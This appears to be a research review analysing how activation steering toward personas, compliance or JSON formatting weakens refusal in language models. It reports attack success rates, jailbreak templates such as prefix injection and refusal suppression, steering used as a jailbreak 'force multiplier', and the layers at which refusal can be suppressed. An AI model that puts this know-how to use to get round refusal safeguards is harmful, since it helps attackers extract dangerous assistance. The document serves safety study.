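Li and colleagues report no test with random vectors, which is needed to interpret the Llama results. The steered personas had an average ASR of 61.8%, and 18 of the 24 were above 50%. When most vectors break refusal, a high ASR for one of them is weak evidence about the trait it represents. Korznikov and colleagues steered the same model with random vectors, and it complied with 4.6% of harmful requests. Their tests can't replace the missing one because they steered at one layer instead of eight, and their judge counted incoherent text as safe.

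One persona on the list, the Reckless Antagonist, is a partial substitute. It is low in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the low end of a trait uses the same vector with a minus sign. This persona therefore gets the exact opposite of the prosocial vector, at the same length and in the same layers. Its ASR on Llama was 73.0%, compared with 3.8% for the neutral persona in the same test as the matched personas. Relative to that baseline, the prosocial vector added 78 points and its opposite added 69, so most of the increase did not depend on the vector's sign.

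The prosocial persona was also not far ahead of the rest. High openness alone, which is not an especially prosocial trait, reached 81.0%, a difference of about three responses out of 380.

Direction did matter for shorter vectors. Each single-trait vector has length 1, and on Llama steering towards high conscientiousness gave 77.2% while steering towards low conscientiousness gave 29.5%. Adding two trait vectors makes a longer one. The cosine similarity between the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors was 0.44 on average, so the length of their sum is about

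$$\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.44} \approx 1.7$$

At this length, the gap between opposite directions shrank to 9 points. Low conscientiousness and low agreeableness gave ASRs of 29.5% and 45.3% separately but 73.0% together. Short vectors probably weaken refusal more in some directions than in others, while long ones probably weaken it in nearly all directions. Length does not fully explain ASR, because the Dark Triad composite, which combines five trait vectors, is longer than the prosocial vector but had a lower ASR.

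The quality of the answers could change this comparison in favour of Li and colleagues. They found that the steered prosocial persona's unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, while Llama Guard labelled some answers from the steered Dark Triad composite unsafe even though they were incoherent. One response to a request for hacking code contained no code. If the Reckless Antagonist's answers were also often degenerate, the prosocial vector produced more usable harmful help than the 9-point gap implies. Li and colleagues give examples of degenerate answers but no count for each persona, so the size of this effect is unknown.

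### Was steering too weak on Gemma and Qwen?

Li and colleagues interpret the low attack success rates of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B under steering as evidence that these models' safeguards withstand it. The vectors may also have been too short to have much effect. A strength of 1 is a smaller relative change in a model with larger activations. Joad and colleagues, for example, had to steer a Gemma model at a far higher strength than a Llama model.

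Steering seems to have barely affected Gemma. The steered ASR was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every persona, from Psychopathy to the prosocial one, compared with 10.7% for the neutral persona without steering. On Qwen3.5-27B, the steered range was 1.5% to 5.2% and the neutral figure was 4.3%. Li and colleagues matched the steering strength to the prompted personas only on Llama, so a low ASR on the other models could mean either that the model became kinder and still refused, or that it never became kinder. Steering was thus the lesser risk for these models at strength 1, but this may not hold at a strength that visibly changes their personality.

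Qwen3.5-9B falls in between. Steering raised the prosocial persona's ASR to 23.5%, three times its prompted level, although high conscientiousness alone gave 3.5% and high agreeableness alone 8.0%. The Competitive Achiever, which is conscientious and extraverted but low in agreeableness, had the highest steered ASR on this model, at 44.5%. Two of the three steered personas with the highest ASRs were low in agreeableness, so these results don't show that agreeableness in particular is the problem.

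### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before answering, which can help it identify harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested ten of the personas on two such models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, with 20 requests in each domain.

Reasoning gave only partial protection against prompted personas. With a system prompt, the ASR averaged 21.5% on DeepSeek and 23.3% on QwQ, about the same as on the standard models. Sample dialogues lowered it to 14.3% and 7.3%. Most of the personas that were dangerous on the standard models were also dangerous on the reasoning models.

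The steering experiments used a raised strength of 4 to make the effects measurable on models of this size. On DeepSeek, the prosocial persona reached 60.0%, the highest of the ten, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona, 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite and 9.4% for the careless persona. On QwQ, the steered average was 9.3%, almost the same as the neutral 9.4%, and no persona stood out. The paradox therefore appeared on one of the two reasoning models.

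The neutral figure for DeepSeek is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the high steering strength, but under their formula a neutral persona has no vector to add, because none of its traits is high or low. If they followed the formula, DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the requests without any steering.

In one respect, DeepSeek is better evidence for the paradox than Llama, because the prosocial vector weakened its refusal and most other vectors did not. Excluding the prosocial and neutral personas, the steered personas had an average attack success rate of about 17%, well below the neutral figure. This group includes the Reckless Antagonist, whose vector is the opposite of the prosocial one.

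Li and colleagues also repeated part of the test at strength 1, with two personas and four of the eight domains. As at strength 4, the prosocial persona had a higher ASR (51.2%) than the careless one (33.8%). These percentages are rough because each is based on 80 answers.

QwQ resisted steering better than DeepSeek, but longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek wrote much more. Li and colleagues searched the chains of thought by matching word patterns and found that QwQ more often recalled a rule or turned back from an answer it had begun to justify. They didn't have people check the matches, and they present the finding as a hypothesis.

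### Conscientiousness, neuroticism and the refusal direction

To explain the Llama results, Li and colleagues compared each trait vector with the refusal direction. Steering towards a trait also pushes the activations towards refusal if the cosine similarity is positive, and away from refusal if it is negative. The table gives the average similarity over layers 8 to 24 and the ASR from steering towards each end of the trait.

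| Trait | Similarity of the high-end vector to refusal | ASR, high end (%) | ASR, low end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

On average, the conscientiousness vector points away from refusal more than any other trait's, although the agreeableness vector does so slightly more in the first five of the eight steered layers. Only the neuroticism vector points towards refusal. The ASRs from steering towards the high end of each trait follow roughly the same pattern. They were 72% to 81% for the three traits with clearly negative similarities to refusal, 48% for extraversion, and 8.7% for neuroticism. This would explain how an anxious persona can be risky when prompted (31.3%) and fairly safe when steered. The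 prompted model plays the anxious, unstable person it reads about, while steering adds a vector that overlaps with refusal.

The angles explain the order of the high ends better than they explain the size of the effects. If steering toward high conscientiousness weakens refusal, steering toward low conscientiousness should strengthen it and bring the ASR below the unsteered 3.3%, but the ASR rose to 29.5%. Steering toward low agreeableness and low openness should also have strengthened refusal, but both gave ASRs above 40%. All the cosines are also small. A similarity of −0.164 corresponds to an angle of about 99 degrees, only 9 degrees past a right angle, so most of each trait vector is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

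Combinations of traits fit even less well. The Anxious Impulsive persona combines low conscientiousness with high neuroticism, and the vectors for both traits point towards refusal. Steering with each trait alone gave attack success rates of 29.5% and 8.7%, the lowest among the single traits, but steering with both gave 73.8%.

Li and colleagues say the account is specific to single traits on Llama and warn that combined traits behave nonlinearly. They found that system prompts with and without sample dialogues produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while the similarity between prompted and steered activations fell to its lowest, below 0.2, in some late layers. They used a steering strength of 4 for some of these comparisons, so the difference between prompting and steering may be smaller at the strength used in the main experiment. The difference is still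 consistent with a prompted persona and a steered one being different states of the model, even when they have the same name.

All five trait vectors had the same sign of similarity to the refusal direction on Qwen3.5-9B as on Llama, but steering Qwen towards high conscientiousness was not dangerous as it was on Llama. It gave an ASR of only 3.5%, close to the 2.8% of Qwen's neutral persona.

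## Why would steering toward a harmless trait weaken refusal?

On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for conscientiousness and agreeableness pointed slightly against the refusal direction, and steering with them weakened refusal. According to the overlap hypothesis, steering with any trait's vector lowers refusal if the vector points partly against the refusal direction and raises it if the vector points partly along that direction, whatever the trait means. If so, a developer could learn little about a trait's safety from its name but could estimate the risk from the angle between its vector and the refusal direction.

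### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that the residual stream holds only two numbers. The first measures refusal, so the refusal direction is $\hat r = (1, 0)$, and the model refuses whenever this number is above 0. The second measures how warm the model sounds. A researcher extracts a warmth vector and gets $v = (-3, 4)$, because the warm sample answers also happened to be more obliging. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is

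$$\cos(v, \hat r) = \frac{v \cdot \hat r}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert \hat r \rVert} = \frac{(-3)(1) + (4)(0)}{5 \times 1} = -0.6$$

Steering and a jailbreak can together make the model comply even when neither would alone. A harmful request produces the activation (2, 1), and the model refuses. Steering at strength 0.5 changes the activation to (0.5, 3), so the model sounds warmer but still refuses. If a jailbreak lowers the first number from 2 to 1, the model still refuses without steering. But steering at strength 0.5 then changes (1, 1) to (−0.5, 3), and the model complies.

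Steering away from warmth at strength −0.5 moves the plain harmful request to (3.5, −1), further from compliance. It also moves a harmless request from (−1, 1) to (0.5, −1), so the model wrongly refuses it.

To remove the overlap, the researcher subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r = (-3, 4) - (-3)(1, 0) = (0, 4)$$

The new vector adds the same warmth but doesn't change the first number. At strength 0.5, it moves the jailbroken request from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the model refuses.

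Overlaps in real models are smaller than in this example. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.18 between a persona vector and the refusal direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random vectors stayed within 0.05 of zero. A small cosine can still produce a large push if the vector is long, because the push along the refusal direction is the vector's length times the cosine. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 pushes the activation 3.6 units against refusal, more than the 3 units of the warmth vector above.

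### Nine behaviours in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards nine behaviours not explicitly tied to refusal: sycophancy, openness, hallucination, acceptance of correction, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness.

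The researchers extracted the vectors from multiple-choice questions, using a method called contrastive activation addition. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged the differences over all the questions. Because the two texts differ only in one letter, the vector can't pick up differences in length or politeness, as it can when it is extracted from free-form answers written by the model.

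They then added each vector at one layer, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Each request came in three forms: plain, with an attack that tells the model how to begin its answer (prefix injection), and with an attack that forbids the usual wording of a refusal (refusal suppression). Both attacks are fixed templates and much weaker than methods that search for a working prompt. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. The researchers left incomprehensible answers out of the attack success rate (ASR), but these made up less than 5% of the answers in nearly every test, so they can't explain the results.

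Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points on plain requests, but under the attacks, steering towards some behaviours often raised the ASR by more than 30. In the two-number model, this could happen because an attack brings a request close to the threshold and a modest push from steering then takes it across. For example, when steered towards sycophancy, Qwen 14B still declined a plain request for help with counterfeiting money but complied under either attack. The unsteered model did not comply under either attack.

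The average absolute change in ASR across all behaviours and strengths was between 1.4 and 20.6 points, depending on the model and the attack. These averages are far smaller than the extremes of 57 and 50 points.

Steering towards sycophancy, openness or self-awareness tended to raise the attack success rate. The meaning of the trait would explain the result for sycophancy, since a flatterer also tends to comply. But it doesn't explain why models complied less often when steered towards opposing LGBTQ rights or coordinating with other AI systems. Reversing the sign of each steering vector roughly reversed its effect.

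Li, Fastowski and colleagues say that steering left the models' general abilities virtually unchanged, but their scores only partly support this. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama-2-7B fell from 59.6% to between 51.1% and 56.0% in all six steered settings they report, and Qwen 7B's score changed by up to 12 points, mostly upwards. Gemma scored 22% throughout, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its score could hardly show a loss of ability.

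### How well the overlap predicts the change

For each vector, Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed how steeply the ASR rises with the steering strength:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict this slope from the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in slope between vectors that the line accounts for.

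| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Under prefix injection, the overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. The vectors that pointed against refusal raised the ASR, as the hypothesis predicts. In Qwen 7B, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised it by about 12.5 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal, or about 19 points more at strength 1.5.

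Qwen 3B had an $R^2$ of only 0.02, but steering changed its ASR under prefix injection by just 1.4 points on average, which left almost no variation to predict. The relationship did appear in this model where steering had a larger effect.

Each line is based on only nine vectors, however, so a correlation of −0.93 (the value for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B under prefix injection) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.99. The relationship is very probably real in these models, but its strength is uncertain.

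Li, Fastowski and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Within the Qwen family, the fitted lines got steeper with size under both attacks, but not on plain requests. Under prefix injection, the slopes for the three 7B models from different families also differed by a factor of more than three. The researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length. If the larger models' vectors were longer, the same cosine would have meant a bigger push.

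The slope also leaves out any harm that steering causes equally in both directions. If steering raises the ASR by the same amount at strengths 1.5 and −1.5, the slope is zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prosocial vector and its opposite, at strengths of 1 and −1, both badly weakened refusal. Their attack success rates differed by only 8.8 points, so the slope would be just 8.8 / 2 = 4.4 points per unit of strength. A high $R^2$ means that overlap predicts which end of a trait is more dangerous, but both ends can still be dangerous.

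### When a lower ASR means refusing everything

A vector that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured how often the Qwen models refused such requests under two vectors from opposite ends of the range of overlap with the refusal direction. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, made the models refuse sharply more harmless requests. Steering towards self-awareness, which points against it, made them refuse fewer.

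The second vector made the models refuse more of everything, without making them better at recognising harm. In the two-number model, this corresponds to the harmless request that crossed the threshold into refusal. If a study of kindness reported only the ASR, readers could misinterpret either a rise or a fall. A kind persona with a higher ASR, for example, may also be giving useful answers to harmless questions that the original model refused.

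### Removing the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the change in ASR or only correlates with it, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each steering vector, as in the worked example, and steered again. The table gives the average size of the change in ASR, in percentage points, before and after the subtraction. Rises and falls both count as positive.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression | Average reduction |
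|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.65 → 3.43 | 1.43 → 1.40 | 3.34 → 2.53 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.54 → 1.16 | 2.82 → 2.13 | 4.88 → 3.69 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.20 → 3.53 | 5.64 → 4.69 | 4.28 → 3.80 | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.87 → 2.36 | 13.45 → 11.18 | 8.21 → 6.18 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.33 → 2.52 | 20.64 → 17.43 | 15.56 → 12.55 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.21 → 1.80 | 12.74 → 10.21 | 17.85 → 14.49 | 19% |

The change shrank in every case, so the overlapping component causes some of the effect. But in the models larger than 3B, the change shrank by only about 15 to 25%. In the two-number model, by contrast, the same subtraction restored refusal completely. Overlap with this one direction therefore predicts the effect much better than it causes it.

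Li, Fastowski and colleagues give two reasons why some of the effect remains after the refusal direction is subtracted from a trait vector. One is that a single direction does not capture all of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control it, so a vector at right angles to one direction can still point against others. If a trait vector that opposes one refusal direction usually opposes its neighbours too, its cosine with that direction would predict the total effect, but subtracting that direction would remove only a fraction of the effect. In line with this, the abstract of Li, Fastowski and colleagues' July 2026 version attributes the effect to overlap with a "latent subspace of refusal behaviour", where their preprint referred to directions.

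The other reason is that the subtraction makes the vector orthogonal to refusal only at the layer where the researchers add it, and later layers may turn some of it back into a push against refusal. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Separating them would require subtracting a whole cone of refusal directions, or repeating the subtraction at every later layer.

General disturbance could also account for part of the remainder. The average in the table includes changes that have the same sign in both steering directions. The regression leaves these changes out, and subtracting the refusal component probably would not remove them.

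Goyal and Daumé also found that most of the safety loss remained after a vector was made orthogonal to refusal, using a different method called partial orthogonalisation. They computed a direction for false refusals, made it orthogonal to the direction for genuine refusals, and removed the remainder from the model's activations. Safety scores on plain harmful requests changed little, by between −0.03 and +0.05. When a jailbreak preceded the request, the score fell by 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.28 for ordinary difference-of-averages steering. In the other three models it fell by 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 or 0.16. The two methods also differ in how they change the activations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

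### Weakened refusal without overlap

Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap as the explanation for their results. They compared the concept vectors that had made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests against a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero. Their results with random vectors don't fit the overlap hypothesis either. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any fixed direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random vectors made the model comply with at least five requests.

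The pattern across requests also doesn't fit a single refusal threshold. If every vector worked by lowering one refusal score, the requests closest to the threshold would be unlocked first, and a vector that unlocked a request far from the threshold would also unlock nearly all the closer ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind. Of the 1,000 concept vectors, 817 unlocked at least one request, but the most harmful vector unlocked only 35 of the 100 requests, and a vector that worked on one request usually failed on another.

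Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors weakened refusal most when added around layer 16 of Llama's 32, and only a little when added in late layers. They infer that steering interferes with the layers that determine whether the model refuses, instead of cancelling a refusal signal that is already complete.

These findings are compatible with the regression, because the two studies measured different things. Korznikov and colleagues looked for any compliance under vectors with almost no overlap with the refusal direction, and the average rate was low. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested which of nine meaningful vectors did more harm in one direction than in the other. A steering vector can probably weaken refusal both by pointing against the refusal direction and by disturbing the layers that produce refusal. A developer who measures the angle between the vector and the refusal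 direction can detect only the first problem.

Steering a model's refusal can also affect its other traits. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop refusing, the models' scores on tests of moral judgement, such as commonsense questions about right and wrong, fell by up to 26%.

### Steering for compliance and for JSON

*Steering Externalities* examines steering that a developer might use to make a product more helpful. The researchers built one vector for compliance and another for the JSON data format, and tested both on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

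The researchers built the compliance and JSON vectors without using any harmful requests. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a short opening that refuses and one that agrees, then took the main direction that separates the two sets of activations. They added this vector at nine layers. For the JSON vector, they compared activations on 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON, and used the average difference at one layer.

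Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector lowered Gemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 18% to 1%, and the other vector raised the share of its formatted answers that were valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

They also lowered refusal on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, without any jailbreak. The researchers scored the answers twice, once with a small classifier trained to detect refusals and once with SORRY-Bench's own judge. The table gives the refusal rate in percent.

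| Model | Judge | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Small classifier | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-2-7B | SORRY-Bench judge | 90 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Small classifier | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | SORRY-Bench judge | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma-7B | Small classifier | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma-7B | SORRY-Bench judge | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Refusal fell in every row, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. For unsteered Llama-3-8B, the measured refusal rates differ by 61 points between judges. The small classifier seems to be wrong, since the same model gave harmful answers to only 2% of the requests in HarmBench. With the JSON vector, refusal fell by only 3 to 5 points according to the SORRY-Bench judge. A change of that size could be chance, because the rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 requests.

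HarmBench gives stronger evidence about the JSON vector, because the researchers used all 400 of its requests and a judge that looks for harmful content. With this vector, the ASR on plain requests rose from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 20% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.3% to 15.5% in Gemma. With the compliance vector, it rose to 16%, 38.5% and 25.5%, respectively. *Steering Externalities* reports no test with random vectors, but these rates are well above the 4 to 5% average that Korznikov and colleagues found with random vectors on similar models.

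The researchers combined steering with an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. The attack alone succeeded on 71 to 77% of the HarmBench requests, and adding the compliance vector raised that to 81 to 94%. The researchers call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, but the vector added about as many percentage points under attack as on plain requests in Llama-2-7B (17 versus 16) and Gemma (22.5 versus 22). In Llama-3-8B it added far fewer under attack (10 versus 36.5), partly because the attack left less room for an increase.

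Two other models fit the researchers' description better. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, the compliance vector raised the ASR from 0% to 2% on plain requests but from 52% to 70% under attack. On gpt-oss-20b, the ASR rose from 0% to 6% on plain requests and from 62% to 84% under attack. Each test used only 50 requests, but the results suggest that steering a well-defended model can look almost harmless on plain requests and still help an attacker considerably.

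### The first few tokens

*Steering Externalities* offers two accounts of why such steering weakens refusal, and one of them concerns how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training often mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with an apology goes on to refuse, but if something makes it begin differently, little else in its training stops it from answering. One piece of evidence is that raising the probability of refusal openings in a model without safety training made it look about as safe as a safety-trained one. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in long conversations, still describes current models this way.

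A model generates each token from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into an opening of $k$ tokens and a continuation:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x) \times P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 90% of the time, and any other opening leads to harmful help 80% of the time. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. If steering lowers the share of refusal openings to 60%, the ASR rises to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, even though other openings lead to harmful help no more often than before. This would explain how a formatting vector can raise the ASR, since an answer in JSON starts with a bracket instead of "I'm sorry".

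To test the account, the researchers took 125 harmful answers that another model had written and fed them, token by token, to the original and the steered model. At each position they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $w$, and $D_t$ is zero when they agree. With both vectors, $D_t$ in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

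The result fits the account but only weakly supports it. The divergence shows that the predictions changed. It does not show that refusal openings became less likely, although the sample answers in the paper do begin differently after steering. Almost any change in a model's willingness to answer would probably produce a peak at the start, because the two models' predictions converge once both have several tokens of a harmful answer to continue from. Testing a random vector, or a trait vector that leaves refusal intact, would have shown whether the peak is specific to steering that weakens refusal.

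Some answers also don't fit this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues found that some steered models opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content anyway, so the usual opening does not guarantee a refusal.

### Harmful requests that look harmless

The second account concerns what happens before the model writes anything. Inside an unsteered model, a simple linear classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. Such a classifier computes a score $w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$ and compares it with a threshold. Steering changes the score to

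$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If $w \cdot v$ is negative, the vector lowers the score of every request by the same amount, and some harmful requests fall below the threshold. This is the overlap hypothesis with the classifier's direction $w$ in place of the refusal direction, which researchers also compute by comparing harmful with harmless requests. The two accounts can therefore both be true of the same model, with the vector making a harmful request look less harmful and the model then being less likely to open with a refusal.

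*Steering Externalities* plots the layer 30 activations of Llama-3-8B using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The researchers drew a line on the plot between the harmful and harmless requests. After steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector.

These percentages deserve little weight. The mapping method is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it distorts distances and directions, so a line on the map may not match any boundary the model uses. The researchers call the map qualitative and the line illustrative. The line also does not predict compliance well, since the two vectors moved almost the same share of requests across it, yet the compliance vector gave nearly twice the ASR on HarmBench (38.5% against 20%).

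It is also unclear whether steering stops the model from representing a request as harmful or only weakens the link between that representation and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, and a map at one late layer mixes them. If the model still represents the request as harmful, a monitor that reads that representation could catch the request even when the model answers.

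### From compliance to kindness

Compliance, JSON formatting and the nine behaviours that Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested are not prosocial traits, so all of this evidence about kindness is indirect. Overlap between the compliance vector and refusal is unsurprising, because the researchers built that vector from the difference between refusing and agreeing. The JSON result is stronger evidence for the overlap hypothesis, because answering in a data format has no obvious connection to refusal.

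A vector that runs from hostile to kind text may also run from harmful to harmless text, because kind sentences are mostly harmless and hostile ones often resemble the text that models learn to refuse. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it partly reflects how the model represents harmful text. Steering toward kindness could therefore weaken refusal for this reason, which does not apply to steering toward JSON.

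This would explain why steering toward a prejudiced view made models refuse more, and why the agreeableness vector on Llama-3.1-8B pointed away from refusal. It remains a conjecture because none of these studies tested where the overlap comes from. One test would be to extract a kindness vector from examples in which the kind response is a refusal, such as declining to help a user hurt someone. If the conjecture is right, that vector should point away from refusal less strongly than one extracted from friendly everyday conversation.

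## Does the model's persona decide whether a refusal is expressed?

Under the overlap hypothesis, steering towards a trait directly weakens the model's refusal signal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* proposes that the signal can remain without producing a refusal. Following earlier work, it divides refusal into three stages: the model detects that a request is harmful, builds the refusal direction, and expresses it as a written refusal in its late layers. In this account, the persona controls whether the third stage happens, so a model with the wrong persona would compute a refusal but still answer the request.

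A developer who wants a kinder model could subtract the refusal component from the kindness vector. This should help if the problem is overlap between that vector and the refusal direction. It would do little if the persona blocks a refusal that the model has already computed, and in that case a persona could be unsafe even if its vector didn't overlap with the refusal direction.

### Steering towards compliance

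The researchers extracted a vector for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at a strength of 3. They then sent each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A response counted as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a listed refusal phrase. Any other response counted as a bypass if either Llama Guard 3 or the StrongREJECT judge rated it harmful, and as degenerate if neither did.

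In further tests, they kept the compliant vector in place and tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction or by removing the compliant direction from the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of responses in each group.

| Intervention | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: bypass | Qwen: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
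| Compliant vector at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Same, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Same, compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
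| Same, removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| Same, removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| Same, removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

The compliant vector almost eliminated refusal in Llama and roughly halved it in Qwen. Fewer than half of Llama's responses became bypasses, and most were labelled degenerate. That label covers more than incoherent text. It probably includes lectures and evasive answers that contain no listed phrase, since 25.9% of Qwen's responses were labelled degenerate without steering and an ordinary chat model rarely writes gibberish. In a separate check, the steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently, which suggests that the vector did not simply break them.

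### Adding refusal back

The paper's argument about where the persona blocks refusal starts from a comparison of adding the refusal direction early and late. Adding it at layer 14, before the compliant vector, did not restore refusal in either model. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5% and Qwen's to its normal level. If the persona blocks refusal late, it would also block an early boost, while a late boost could avoid the block.

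The early addition is poor evidence for this because the judges' scores conflict sharply. In Llama, Llama Guard rated 98.1% of the responses unsafe, which produced the bypass rate of 95.8%. But the average StrongREJECT score was 0.008 out of 1, and another judge, which scored each response from 0 to 3 for how much harmful information it leaked, gave an average of 0.01. The responses almost never contained harmful help. The two vectors together may have damaged the text so badly that the model could neither refuse nor comply.

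Another result points the same way. Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 85.9%, but when refusal was also added at layer 14, the rate reached only 31.9%. Under either account, adding refusal should not lower the refusal rate. The researchers acknowledge that adding refusal at an early layer may fail for a separate reason, and they base their main claim on the removals.

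The late additions are more informative. Neither model refused any of the 50 harmless questions when refusal was added at layer 22, or at layers 22 and 24, so the models must still have been treating harmful and harmless requests differently. This supports the first half of the gate account, that the model still recognises the harm. However, questions such as how a refrigerator works are an easy test for false refusal.

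### Removing the compliant direction

The most striking result in the table is the return of Llama's refusal rate to 96.8% when the researchers removed the compliant direction at layer 20. But they had added the compliant vector at the same layer, immediately before. If $\hat v$ is the compliant vector $v$ rescaled to length 1, removing everything along it from the steered activation $h + \alpha v$ gives

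$$(h + \alpha v) - \big((h + \alpha v)\cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the steering strength, so the result would be the same if the researchers had steered at a strength of 300 or not at all. The test therefore shows that Llama can refuse without its natural component along the compliant direction, but it shows little about how steering suppresses refusal.

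The removal at layer 18 is uninformative for the opposite reason. It happens two layers before the vector is added, so the full vector still enters the stream at layer 20 and refusal stays as low as before. The paper takes this as evidence that the persona acts only in a band of late layers, but any vector added at layer 20 would have produced the same pattern.

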